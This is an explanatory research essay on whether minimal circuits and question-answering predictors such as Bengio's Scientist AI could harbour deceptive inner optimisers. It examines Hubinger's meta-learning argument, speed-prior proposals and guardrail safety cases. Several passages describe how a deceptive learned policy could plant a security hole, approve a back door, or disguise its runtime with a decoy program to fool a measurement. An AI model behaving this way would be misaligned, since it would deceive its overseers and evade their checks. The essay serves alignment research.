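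A theorem about the exact minimum might also not apply to circuits slightly larger than it. Suppose the smallest predictor has a million gates and is honest, while a deceptive one needs 50,000 more. A search that only gets within 5 percent of the minimum could return either. To be useful, a theorem would have to cover every circuit within some distance of the minimum, and real training would have to be able to get that close.

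## The meta-learning argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive

The smallest circuit for a task might contain no deceptive agent and still create one while it runs. Evan Hubinger based an argument on this possibility in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), a response to Christiano's question. If the smallest circuit has to learn something new for each input, we can infer little from its small size about what it will learn.

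Inner learning is learning or search that a program carries out while running. Suppose the typist's company sells its predictor to other firms, and the predictor receives 500 old messages from a typist who was not in its training data. Its gates are fixed, but the circuit can still infer her habits from the messages and use those habits to predict what she types next. The circuit then contains a learning procedure, which produces a second predictor inside the first.

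### The construction

Hubinger models each task as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a sequence of decisions. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for choosing the starting state, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and its return is its expected total reward. In the typing example, the state consists of the old messages and the text so far, each action is a guess at the next character, and a correct guess earns a reward.

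The argument also needs a test, C, for whether a policy behaves deceptively. Hubinger counts a policy as deceptive if it generalizes from its training in a way that leads to a malign failure, even if it wasn't pretending during training.

Now take n tasks, M₁ to Mₙ, one for each typist. Let Vᵢ(π) be the return of policy π on task Mᵢ, and consider every circuit that meets the requirement

(V₁(π) + … + Vₙ(π)) / n ≥ b

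for some standard b. Call the smallest of these circuits π_learn. Hubinger assumes that π_learn works by searching for a good policy for whichever task it faces, and then running that policy.

The next assumption is that the search goes wrong on one of these tasks, M_bad. For the typist in M_bad, the search might find a policy that is a small planner with its own goal. The planner would predict her old messages well, because the search would otherwise reject it, and later write a security hole into her code.

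Hubinger then combines all n tasks into a single task, M*. Its states are the states of all the original tasks, kept separate even where two of them look alike. Each run starts in one of the tasks, chosen at random. Actions, transitions and rewards are the same as in that task, and the run never moves to another.

Since each task comes up one time in n, the return of a policy on M* is

V*(π) = (V₁(π) + … + Vₙ(π)) / n.

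The requirement V*(π) ≥ b is therefore the same inequality as before, so the same circuits meet it and the smallest is again π_learn. One run in n starts in M_bad, where π_learn finds the deceptive planner and runs it. So M* is a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

A circuit can also fail badly on one task and still meet a standard for average performance. If 1,000 tasks are scored from 0 to 1 and the standard is an average of 0.99, a circuit that scores 0.995 on 999 of them and 0 on the last passes with an average of 0.994. The deception might not lower the score at all if it occurs only in situations that almost never arise in training.

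### What is assumed and what is proved

| Claim | Status | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| For some natural set of tasks, the smallest circuit searches for a policy and runs it | Assumed | People use machine learning for such tasks |
| On at least one of those tasks, the search returns a deceptive policy | Assumed | Fast searches tend to find simple programs, and these may be agents with simple goals |
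| The smallest circuit for the set is also the smallest for the combined task | Proved | Both must satisfy the same inequality |
| Some single task has a deceptive minimal circuit | Follows from the other three | |

The second assumption relies on the same idea as the simple deceptive program described earlier. For a hard enough task, the shortest program is probably an optimizer with a simple objective, and few simple objectives match what the designer wants. Hubinger warns that this argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems.

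The argument about simplicity can apply even though the outer penalty is on the number of gates. If simple patterns produce most real data, a quick, accurate learning procedure has to favor simple explanations at least somewhat. Hubinger suggests that one could then read the whole argument as a reduction to the claim that simplicity priors are malign.

An informal version of the argument can start with a set of tasks that call for learning, then add a task, M_bad, on which learning goes wrong. But adding M_bad could change the smallest circuit, for example by making it worthwhile to handle that task separately. The formal version avoids this problem by including M_bad from the start. This requires the stronger assumption that the smallest circuit for the whole set, including M_bad, still goes wrong on M_bad.

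Any sufficiently varied environment has a structure similar to that of the combined task, so the task is less contrived than it may look. Hubinger cites *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), in which Ortega and colleagues observe that inner learning can arise unintentionally when a learner has limited capacity and a single process generates all its data. A commenter objected that their proof shows only that data from one source can be equivalent to data from many, and doesn't address search inside the trained model. Hubinger agreed about the proof but took the paper's wider point to be that a model can acquire a learning algorithm even when nobody set it a learning task.

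### A reduction from one open question to another

The proof works for any property, not only deception, because C could be any test, as a commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out. For example, if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks plays a wrong note on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task also plays a wrong note. The proof needs only a circuit that is minimal for the set and deceptive on one of its tasks, so it doesn't use the assumption about searching.

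The commenter added that the reverse is trivially true, because if a single task has a deceptive minimal circuit, then so does the set that contains only that task. The questions about sets and single tasks are therefore equivalent, and both remained open after the proof.

Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than the post suggested, and replied that the details about learning make its assumptions plausible. That defense is reasonable, but it leaves the account of learning as the only evidence that minimal circuits can be deceptive, since the proof would be valid even if no minimal circuit ever learned anything.

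### Whether a minimal circuit would learn or store

The most direct challenge to that story is that the smallest circuit might not need to learn. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write a program that recognizes images. Another commenter argued that such a program would be faster than training if we had it, and a minimal circuit is by definition the best circuit that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. People hope minimization will remove deception because it removes all unnecessary computation. By the same reasoning, it should remove the search and keep only the result. With several tasks, the circuit could identify the task and then run a stored policy for it.

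Hubinger answers that storage grows with the number of tasks, while the size of a learning procedure does not. Suppose a stored predictor for one typist takes a million gates, and a circuit that can learn any typist's habits takes a billion. Storing all the predictors takes fewer gates for fewer than 1,000 typists, but the learner is smaller for more than 1,000. Hubinger accepts that the minimal circuit will probably look like a lookup table when there are few tasks, and expects a learning circuit to be smaller beyond some finite number of tasks.

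Hubinger's example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl. Gradient descent does this by starting from a guess and repeatedly stepping downhill. Hubinger would be surprised if any method were faster for the infinite set of all convex functions, and he thinks gradient descent would be hard to beat even for a large finite set.

The convex functions e^x − ax, where a is positive, illustrate both sides of the dispute. Suppose a circuit receives a and has to find the x that minimizes the function. A table covering every 32-bit value of a needs about four billion entries. A few dozen steps of gradient descent, at perhaps 100,000 gates each, need only a few million gates. But the answer is always the natural logarithm of a, so a circuit that computes logarithms doesn't need gradient descent.

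The commenter ended up close to this view, accepting that a giant table won't work for unlimited inputs but suggesting that the best circuit might combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. Only someone who didn't know those heuristics would need learning. Convex functions in general have no shared formula like the logarithm, so Hubinger's example still holds. It makes it plausible that minimal circuits optimize, but the argument requires them to search through policies, which could be deceptive, and gradient descent on a convex function returns only a number.

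A rough calculation suggests when a circuit that searches for answers is smaller than one that stores them. A table with no pattern to exploit needs on the order of 2^n / n gates per output bit for an n-bit input, which is about 2^93 for a 100-bit input. A search that takes 2^40 steps needs at most roughly (2^40)^2 = 2^80 gates. Search therefore needs fewer gates unless it takes close to exponential time, and even then the two may be similar in size. But real tasks have patterns that heuristics can exploit without searching, and nobody knows how small the best heuristics are.

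### Whether training selects for inner search

Engineers choose a network of fixed size and adjust its parameters by gradient descent to reduce its errors. They do not look for minimal circuits, so a true theorem about minimal circuits might have little bearing on trained networks. The 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that there is little reason to expect this training to produce inner search. Search makes a program shorter, because a simple objective can replace a complicated policy, but it uses computation and memory that the network could have used to run a better policy. When computation is fixed and there is no strong pressure toward short descriptions, the shorter length may not make up for that loss.

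This objection concerns what training typically produces, whereas Hubinger asked whether penalizing computation could rule out deception completely. A network might almost never search internally but still do so on the one task where searching is dangerous. The two sides may also mean different things by "search". Comparing many candidates one by one takes a lot of computation, but a procedure that uses what it has learned to narrow the options could be efficient enough for a network to acquire.

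Developments since 2022 have made the objection less reassuring. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write long chains of reasoning, in which the models often try an approach, abandon it and try another. Training evidently can favor something like search when a model can reason at length. Trying several approaches to a problem is still quite different from searching over complete policies, one of which then controls the network's behavior.

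### Why the fastest search does not find the fastest program

Suppose inner learning does occur. A penalty on computation applies to the whole process, and the program that the process finds may account for very little of the total. The running time of a simple inner search is

n × (g + r + s) + r*,

where n is the number of candidates, g is the time to generate one, r is the time to run it on the examples, s is the time to score the result, and r* is the time to run the winner on the actual question.

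Suppose the search tries 1,000 candidates, each of which takes 100 steps to generate, 10,000 to run and 100 to score. The search takes 10.2 million steps, and the winner's final run takes another 10,000, about 0.1 percent of the total. Even if another 1,000 candidates included a program twice as fast, trying them would add 10.2 million steps to save 5,000. The fastest search therefore accepts the first program that is good enough.

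With the same numbers, a deceptive winner may incur hardly any penalty. If plotting makes it 10 percent slower, its final run takes 1,000 extra steps, which adds about 0.01 percent to the total. Slower candidates also take longer to test, but the search can avoid that extra time only by identifying them before running them.

If the circuit uses the winning program many times, a time penalty on the whole process would instead favor a longer search for a faster program. Over a million questions, a program that saves 5,000 steps each time saves 5 billion steps, about 500 times the extra steps needed to find it. On this view, inner learning is most dangerous when a system learns something new for each question and uses it only briefly.

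Extending a safety guarantee to whatever the circuit learns is difficult, and Hubinger calls this problem "forwarding the guarantee". He concludes that a penalty on computation might be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

### Attempts to pass the penalty on

The AI safety researcher James Lucassen, mentored by Hubinger, spent the summer of 2022 looking for a prior that would pass itself on and found that almost nothing worked. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review published that December, discusses these attempts and adds another.

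Ideally, a prior would reproduce itself, meaning that the search that scores best under it would use the same prior to rank its own candidates. Lucassen tested this idea on dovetailing, a search that runs the first program for one step, then adds a second program and runs both for a step, and so on. A designer can tune the search by changing how many programs it adds per step. Adding programs faster favors quick programs, while running them for longer favors short ones.

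Lucassen could not find a self-reproducing setting even in this simple case. One difficulty is that similar settings can have very different lengths. A ratio of 1 to 1 takes almost no bits to write down, while 100 to 101 takes about 13, yet the two searches behave almost identically. A slight change in the outer prior can therefore cause a jump in the inner one. Theorems that guarantee a fixed point usually require the mapping to be continuous or order-preserving, and nobody has shown that this one is either. According to the 2022 review, dovetailing may also be a poor model, because switching between programs takes extra time, which a time penalty would discourage.

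Another of Lucassen's ideas was to forbid sharing results inside a circuit. Inputs may go to any number of gates, but each gate's output may go to only one place, so the circuit is a tree. If part of the tree were larger than its job required, replacing it with a smaller equivalent would shrink the whole tree. Every part of a minimal tree is therefore minimal too, and the guarantee seems to carry over to the parts that solve individual tasks.

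The restriction can greatly increase the size of a circuit. The four-gate circuit from the previous section, which checks whether exactly one of two inputs is true, can be chained to check whether an odd number of 1,024 inputs are true. The chain takes 4,092 gates if it can reuse intermediate results. If it has to recompute them each time they are needed, even a well-balanced version takes about 1.4 million. A learning procedure reuses results constantly, so the rule that makes every part minimal probably also prevents the circuit from learning much.

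Lucassen also considered giving the model a tool that tests candidate programs and returns only their average score on a large training set. The designer would count only a small fraction of the tool's computation, so that the winner's own running time would make up more of the total. In the example above, if testing didn't count at all, the total would be 100,000 steps for generating candidates and 10,000 for running the winner. The winner's share would rise from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, but generating candidates would now make up most of the total, and the programs that are quickest to generate tend to be simple. The model could also disguise other work as a candidate program so that less of that work is counted.

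A more explicit design lets the model either answer the question or write a program that will answer it, and penalizes only the program that gives the final answer. If the next program receives the same question, the model can take any amount of time to find the answer and then write the program "return 7", which is very fast. If the model must write the program without the question, it cannot tailor the program to the task, which was the reason for inner learning.

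The new proposal in the 2022 review is meant to measure the winner's running time from outside. The designer pauses training to train altered copies of the model. Each copy must do as well as possible on the task with less time than the original and without giving the original's answer. The designer hopes each copy will run the same search and return the best answer it had found before the winner started. The designer then varies the time limit to look for the point where the copies' answers change, which should be where the winner's run begins. In the example, the original takes 10.21 million steps and the winner starts at 10.2 million, so the designer would penalize the 10,000-step difference.

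The review lists several reasons why this could fail. Retraining might change the search, which would make the difference between the two running times meaningless. If the model runs several candidates at once, no single point separates the winner from the rest. A search that keeps its best result so far might also return one from much earlier, so the answers may change at the wrong place. The method is also slow, because a winner that takes 10,000 steps requires around 14 extra rounds of training every time the designer calculates the penalty.

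A deceptive winner could also exploit the measurement. It could plot and find the correct answer, then finish with a short program that looks separate and only outputs that answer. The measurement would find the boundary before this decoy, making the winner appear very fast. The review suggests varying the time limits at random to expose such decoys, but the designer would then be trying to outwit a model that may already be deceptive, which the review recommends avoiding.

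An appendix to the review describes a failed attempt to change the tasks instead of the penalty. Some training tasks would come partly solved, so that the model could finish them with quick heuristics and later combine those heuristics to solve whole tasks. But some questions, including many yes-or-no questions, have no useful partial solution. The model might also use heuristics for the partly solved tasks and still solve whole tasks by search. The biggest problem is that an unfamiliar task may have no ready heuristic, so the model would have to search in the situations where deception is most worrying.

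A time penalty on the whole network pushes the inner search toward fast programs even without a special mechanism, because gradient descent adjusts the inner learner along with everything else. But this pressure is only proportional to the time the search can save, which in the example was 5,000 steps out of 10.2 million.

### Whether minimization itself is at fault

A later commenter on Christiano's 2018 post, apparently Christiano himself, accepts Hubinger's argument as a reasonably convincing answer to the original question. The commenter then asks whether the search for minimal circuits ever causes the deception, or whether something else always does.

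In Hubinger's construction, the immediate cause of the deception is the inner search, which does not look for minimal circuits. If minimization is safe, having the inner search minimize as well could make it safe. The comment describes how training might encourage this. Suppose a model forecasts whether the typist's company will still exist in twenty years, which nobody can check in time. The best evidence for the forecast is that it came from an inner predictor the model had found, one that did well on past companies.

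The model could have found its inner predictor through a careless search or through one that penalizes computation. Where the two searches yield predictors that disagree, an evaluator who understands why penalizing computation is safer should trust the second predictor more. Rewarding forecasts the evaluator trusts would then push the model toward the safer search. The designer would not need a prior that the model's inner search automatically inherits, because the evaluator would ask the model to take the same precautions the designer took.

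This depends on the safe search being competitive, meaning that it finds predictors about as good for about the same amount of computation. If it isn't, minimization can contribute to the problem. Suppose a circuit with an unsafe inner search takes a billion gates and one with a safe inner search takes 1.1 billion. If both do equally well in training, minimization selects the unsafe one because safety takes more gates. According to the comment, it is totally unclear whether the approach can be applied recursively in this way, but it is plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't discourage researchers from penalizing computation.

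## Minimal predictors that answer any question

Hubinger's argument applies to a network only if its task is made up of many tasks, as answering questions in natural language is. The Predictor in Bengio's Scientist AI proposal takes any question and a proposed answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right given its training data. The same network could be asked whether a bridge will hold a truck or, given 500 messages from a supplier, whether the supplier is bluffing. The circuit argument might therefore apply to it.

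### Matching the parts

| Hubinger's construction | Question-answering network |
|---|---|
| One of the n tasks | One question |
| The starting state, which identifies the task | The wording of the question |
| An action | The probability that the network reports |
| An average return of at least b | An average training loss below some level |
| The search for a policy | The inference the network carries out for that question |
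| M_bad, where the search finds a deceptive policy | A question on which the inference settles on a malign hypothesis |

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that averages the loss over questions. If Q(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to statement y in context x, the objective is

J(Q) = Σ π(x, y) × J_xy(Q), summed over all questions (x, y).

Here J_xy(Q) is the loss on one question, and π(x, y) is that question's share of training. If every share is 1/n, requiring J(Q) to stay below some level is Hubinger's inequality with losses in place of returns. So if the smallest network that meets this requirement uses a malign hypothesis for even one question, "answer any question" is a task with a deceptive minimal circuit.

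The match is imperfect because most questions share the same data, whereas each typist in the earlier example had her own messages. A question-answering network can store what it learns from its training data in its weights once, and then needs no new learning to answer whether Paris is in France. For harder questions, it must work out the consequences of what it has stored. Only questions that come with their own data, such as the supplier's 500 messages, require learning in the full sense.

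### Whether the network infers afresh for each question

The network can't store every answer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, and even if only one in 10^40 makes sense, that leaves 10^40 questions. But the network could store a limited number of models and use the question's wording to choose among them, much as a commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* suggested for circuits.

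Researchers can study this choice through in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the examples as temporary training data. The weights hold a general procedure, and the network's internal activity holds what that procedure extracts from the prompt.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) tested a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each prompt contained examples from one of two families of functions. In the first, the output was a weighted sum of five input numbers plus noise. In the second, each number first passed through a curve that flattens large values. The network had to estimate the weights and infer which family the examples came from. The transformer's behavior closely followed the best Bayesian prediction, which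 has an exact formula for both families. Its uncertainty about the family faded after a few examples, leaving mainly the error that even an ideal learner would make.

Networks can do this for more complicated models too. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reviews work by Reuter and colleagues in which a transformer took in a whole dataset and estimated the posterior over the latent variables behind it. The transformer often matched or came close to slow standard methods, including on real-world data.

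Other results fit the idea that the network stores a set of models. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a mode in which the network uses the prompt to compute a posterior weight for each task it memorized during training, then looks up each task's prediction and averages the predictions using those weights. This matches the commenter's proposal, except that the network weights the tasks instead of choosing one. The paper's theorem proves that a transformer can work this way, but not that training will make it do so.

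The method a network uses seems to depend on its training. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that, for linear regression, the method a network applies within the prompt changes with the diversity of its training tasks. Hubinger's account also predicts a shift from storing to learning as the number of tasks grows. A network trained on questions about everything would see very diverse tasks, so the premise that it makes a new inference for each question is plausible, at least for questions that supply data.

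The evidence is weaker for ordinary language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the correct posterior for a natural-language task, so earlier experiments could not distinguish real Bayesian computation from rules of thumb or memorized templates. A network may appear to weigh hypotheses about the supplier when it has only recognized a familiar kind of message.

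The inference may also differ from the search in Hubinger's construction, which finds one policy and then runs it. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes inference in deep transformers as a distributed process that adapts from layer to layer, with no obvious point at which a finished program starts running. If the network averages over hypotheses, a malign one needs a large weight to change the prediction much. Suppose honest hypotheses assign a 40 percent chance to some harm and a malign one assigns zero. The average is 38 percent if the malign hypothesis has 5 percent of the weight, and 2 percent if it has 95 percent. In the second case, a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 5 percent chance of harm would allow the action.

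### Questions that could lead to a malign hypothesis

The regression experiments support the premise that networks infer anew, but they provide no evidence on whether such inference would ever select a malign hypothesis. The hypotheses in these experiments are formulas, such as a weighted sum of five numbers, which cannot have goals.

A question that includes examples of human behavior is more worrying. Suppose the company pastes in 500 pieces of code, each with a security reviewer's verdict, and asks whether a new piece is safe. One hypothesis uses the flaws that make code unsafe to predict the verdict. Another models the reviewer and predicts what he would say. If the reviewer is a saboteur who judged the first 500 pieces correctly but would approve a back door in the new one, both hypotheses fit the data equally well but give different answers about the new piece. The second is malign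 because the saboteur's goal shapes its prediction, and it doesn't need to simulate a civilization.

A small network might implement the second hypothesis because it needs a model of people anyway. Reusing that model for one more reviewer could take fewer gates than learning how security flaws work. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* makes the related objection that a model trained on human data can play a malicious character.

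Training works against this if it includes enough questions where the reviewer is wrong and the correct answer is known. Scientist AI also helps by labeling claims by source, which lets the network predict the saboteur's verdict without accepting it as true. The danger remains on questions where training never showed the verdict differing from the truth.

It is harder to see how a malign hypothesis would arise when the supplied data don't come from a schemer. Some of the network's hypotheses would have to be rich enough to contain a planner. A single pass through the network's layers allows perhaps thousands of sequential steps, far too few to simulate the evolution of a civilization, so the planner would need to be in the weights already or be very easy to build from parts already there.

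The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so a planner would have to plan again each time or store its conclusion in the weights. But this also means that a program inferred for one question runs only once, so a time penalty does little to make it fast.

### What an average permits

If a network is allowed an error rate of 0.1 percent over a million equally weighted questions, it can get a thousand of them wrong. Suppose the answers to 200 of those questions determine whether dangerous code runs. If errors are spread at random, the network will probably get all 200 right. But it could get all 200 wrong and still meet the standard, as long as it made no more than 800 errors on the rest.

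Scoring the probabilities instead of counting errors makes the standard somewhat stricter. Under logarithmic scoring, giving a harm a probability of 1 percent when the posterior assigns it 50 percent adds about 2.3 bits of expected loss. If the standard allows an average loss of 0.001 bits above the ideal, the network can give about 430 such answers in a million.

Minimizing circuit size favors using up this allowance. If correct answers to the thousand hardest questions would take 50 million extra gates, the smallest circuit that meets the standard leaves those gates out. The resulting errors may be harmless guesses, but meeting the standard doesn't require those answers to be honest. Gradient descent doesn't stop at a fixed standard like this, but a network of limited size still has to do badly on some questions, and doing badly on rare ones raises the average loss least.

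Demanding a correct answer to every question would close the gap, but nobody could check 10^40 answers. Bengio and colleagues instead require that questions about harm make up some minimum share of the training weight. If that share is 10 percent, an overall error rate of 0.1 percent allows at most 1 percent of the questions about harm to be answered wrongly. Without a minimum share, all of them could be.

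Even so, a guardrail that answers a million safety questions could then make 10,000 errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, those 10,000 errors would be enough for a chatbot to gradually cause severe harm to 100 users, with the guardrail missing about 100 dangerous turns for each user. Their safety case therefore relies on both the average and an argument that such coordinated patterns of error are rare among possible networks.

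The case also leaves out harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause, for example if the company runs harmful code that the network wrongly approved. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system, says the case rests on assumptions, isn't an absolute guarantee, and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. From outside, a single dishonest answer from a malign hypothesis would look much like one of those mistakes.

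### A target without preferences

Bengio's first reply to the worry about hidden goals is to train the network to match the Bayesian posterior. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this posterior to the laws of physics, which predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the network gives the exact posterior probability for every question. The posterior would then fully determine a perfectly trained network's answers.

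They also define precisely what it means for a predictor to have no preferences. A predictor is "consequence-invariant" if swapping some possible futures, along with the matching statements in every question, never changes its answers, as long as the swap leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged.

In one example, a marker on a line moves one step left or right at random, and publishing a forecast of a right step makes that step more or less likely. A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to position 10 would push it right from every position below 10. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because left and right are interchangeable, so if it pushes right at position 5, it must push equally hard to the left at position −5. It could still push the marker toward zero from both sides, since swapping left and right leaves that pattern unchanged. Protection therefore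 depends on how many such symmetries the world has and on whether the network's questions can express them.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, for a finite dataset, the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. The proof applies to the training target, not to the trained network. A network will almost certainly lack this property at the start of training, so they require only that the training process treat swapped networks alike. They acknowledge that this requirement is strong and hard to verify from a network's answers.

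### No reward for future accuracy

The second reply concerns what training rewards. A predictor rewarded for accuracy after release could gain by making the world more predictable or by persuading engineers to give it more computing power. Bengio therefore rules out training on errors that the system makes, or expects to make, in the real world. Engineers can follow this rule with a finite network, as long as they also don't choose between versions of it based on what happened after release.

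Forecasts that influence their own outcomes need special treatment. Suppose a bank will almost certainly fail if the published chance of failure is above 50 percent, and will almost certainly survive otherwise. A forecast of either 5 percent or 95 percent could then prove accurate, and a predictor that picked one would be choosing whether the bank fails. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking during training only what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, without rewarding the answer's effect. They note that how to ensure accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

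The Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, then has to choose between 5 and 95 percent by following explicit rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) likewise assigns the problem of multiple consistent answers to the Scaffold rather than the Predictor.

These rules remove an important reason for a network to acquire goals, but the circuit argument still applies. Hubinger's circuit isn't rewarded for steering the world either. He describes it as sincerely trying to find a good policy and sometimes finding a bad one. A question-answering network could likewise be trained without any reward for steering the world and still reach a malign hypothesis on the question about the code reviewer. Training would penalize the resulting answer only to the extent that it differed from the posterior on questions that carried enough weight.

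### Trusting confident answers

Bengio's next reply accepts that the network may fail to give answers it could work out. The user treats a statement as true if the network's probability for it is close to one, false if it is close to zero, and unknown otherwise. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, a confident answer can be trusted, but the result may be "unknown" even for something the network has learned. A guardrail can tolerate this by blocking any action that it isn't confident is safe.

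Bengio and colleagues use a number ρ to define the failure they want to avoid. With ρ = 0.1, the network fails on a question if it assigns a statement a probability above 95 percent when the posterior probability is below 90 percent, or below 5 percent when the posterior probability is above 10 percent. They prove that the share of questions in actual use on which the network fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

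The proof is short because it relies mainly on the assumption that the share of questions with a gap of any fixed size between the network and the posterior shrinks to zero. Every failure is a gap of more than ρ/2, here 5 percentage points, so the share of failures also shrinks to zero. This result is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how much training is enough. The paper acknowledges that after finite training the network may be overconfident on rare questions, and compares these to experiments in untested conditions that overturn an established theory.

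The circuit argument depends on such rare questions. A malign hypothesis that takes over on one question in a million barely raises the failure rate, and its answer to that question may be "safe" with 99 percent confidence, so blocking uncertain answers wouldn't stop it.

### Asking about probability intervals

Whether an action will cause harm is usually uncertain in advance, so the network should rarely assign harm a probability near 0 or 1. Bengio's solution is to ask the network about the probability of harm instead. Once the prior and the data are fixed, the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 5 percent" is either true or false. The network can therefore assign that statement a probability near 0 or 1 even when the harm itself is uncertain.

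The user needs a margin for the network's error. If the network's estimates are within one percentage point of the posterior, an estimate below 4 percent guarantees a posterior below 5 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove the general version of this guarantee, but the error bound holds only with high probability. If the bound fails on one question in a thousand, the margin doesn't protect the user on that question.

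Their results also don't give a numerical bound on the error for a particular network, though more computation should shrink it. Asking the network about its own accuracy isn't an independent check, because the same inference produces that answer. If a malign hypothesis led the network to put the probability of harm at 1 percent, it could also lead the network to answer that the posterior is below 5 percent, and the two answers would be consistent.

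### Narrowing the questions

If danger comes from a few kinds of questions, designers could block them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two limits for a public version of Scientist AI. Users could ask only about facts, not about what someone would say, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave. The second limit would exclude, for example, asking what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Another copy of the system would filter out these questions and any others likely to cause serious harm.

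This would exclude the most obvious requests for a simulated schemer, but also many of the questions people want predictors to answer, such as whether the supplier is bluffing. A guardrail could hardly follow the same rule, because the harm an action causes usually depends on how people and other AI systems respond. The filter also offers limited protection if it has the same flaw as the network it guards.

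Answers to factual questions can still lead people to build agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer, where the answer might be a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor returns only probabilities, so it wouldn't write the plan. But a user could submit thousands of plans, ask how likely each is to succeed and carry out the one with the highest probability, which might include building an agent.

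Limits on release can keep users from reaching M_bad, but they also leave the trained network unchanged. To change which network is smallest, designers would have to narrow the questions the standard covers. A predictor for chemistry alone faces fewer kinds of tasks, so stored methods may be enough. A limit on question length could rule out questions that include a large dataset, which are the clearest reason for the network to learn something new. Bengio and colleagues already assume questions of bounded length, but they don't propose a bound short enough to exclude such datasets.

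A predictor trained only on chemistry might have little need for inner learning, but it would be less reliable on any other question that got past the restriction. *Learning Source Structure* cites 2024 experiments in which capable transformers stayed close to the Bayesian answer on the families of functions they had trained on but departed from it on others. In experiments by Reuter and colleagues, however, networks often stayed close to the Bayesian answer on unfamiliar data.

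## Theories written as programs or causal graphs

Even when the questions are narrowed, the network can still use any hidden computation to answer them. Another defense restricts the theories behind the answers by requiring the system to write each theory as a program or a causal graph. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) combines the two formats. Natural-language statements name the latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly, and code describes the mechanisms that connect them.

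### One theory in two formats

Suppose patients who take a certain drug often feel dizzy. The drug may cause the dizziness, but so may the infection it treats, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly for severe infections. A three-line probabilistic program can express this theory. Such a program makes random choices, which define a probability distribution over data. In the program below, flip(p) is true with probability p, and true counts as 1 in arithmetic.

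```
severe = flip(0.2)
drug   = flip(0.9 if severe else 0.1)
dizzy  = flip(0.05 + 0.05*drug + 0.45*severe)
```

Each run produces one imaginary patient. The simplest way to take evidence into account is rejection sampling, which runs the program many times and discards the runs that contradict the evidence. In 1,000 runs, about 260 patients take the drug and about 107 of those are dizzy, so the theory gives a patient on the drug a 41 percent chance of dizziness, compared with 6 percent for a patient not taking it.

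A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, without cycles, in which a stated mechanism generates each variable from its direct causes. The same theory has arrows from "severe" to "drug", from "severe" to "dizzy" and from "drug" to "dizzy", with these mechanisms:

| Variable | Direct causes | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| severe | None | 0.2 |
| drug | severe | 0.9 if severe, 0.1 if not |
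| dizzy | severe, drug | 0.55 with both, 0.50 with severe only, 0.10 with drug only, 0.05 with neither |

Multiplying the mechanisms gives the probability of any complete case:

P(severe, drug, dizzy) = P(severe) × P(drug | severe) × P(dizzy | severe, drug).

### What the formats are for

We can use either format to predict the effect of an intervention. If a hospital gave everyone the drug, infection severity would no longer affect who takes it. To model this, we replace the second line of the program with "drug = true" and keep the other lines. The chance of dizziness is then 19 percent, compared with 14 percent if nobody takes the drug. The drug adds only 5 percentage points, even though the rate of dizziness is 35 points higher among patients who take it than among those who don't.

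People can also test the parts separately. Prescription records are evidence about the second line, and a randomized trial is evidence about the third. A doctor who reads the theory can object that it leaves out the patient's age. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, gives a similar reason for writing such models as code: people can inspect, replay and verify the code separately from the network that wrote it.

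Finally, an explicit theory should limit hidden computation. The drug theory uses three random choices and a little arithmetic, which is too little computation to simulate a civilization.

A readable theory can still have its causal arrows backwards. Suppose we reverse the arrow between severity and the drug, so that the program first samples whether each patient takes the drug, with probability 0.26, and then samples whether the illness is severe, with probability 0.69 for patients who take the drug and 0.03 for the others. Apart from rounding, this program assigns every possible set of patient records the same probability as the original program does, but it predicts that 41 percent of patients would be dizzy if everyone took the drug. No amount of passive data can distinguish the two theories, so we would need an experiment or background knowledge about how doctors prescribe.

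### How little the formats exclude

A general probabilistic programming language can express any computation, because it is an ordinary programming language with random choices added. The cellular automaton from Christiano's argument is therefore a valid probabilistic program, even though it makes no random choices.

Causal graphs exclude just as little if their mechanisms can be deterministic. We can turn the four-gate circuit that predicts the typist's sign-offs into a causal graph by making each gate a variable and the gate's inputs its direct causes. An AND gate becomes a variable that is true with probability 1 when both causes are true and with probability 0 otherwise. Any Boolean circuit can be converted this way, so a causal graph can be deceptive if a minimal circuit can.

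Labeling the variables doesn't prevent this, because the labels don't affect the calculation. A variable called "severe" could carry any signal. If mechanisms can contain arbitrary code, the mechanism for a single variable can contain an entire hidden program.

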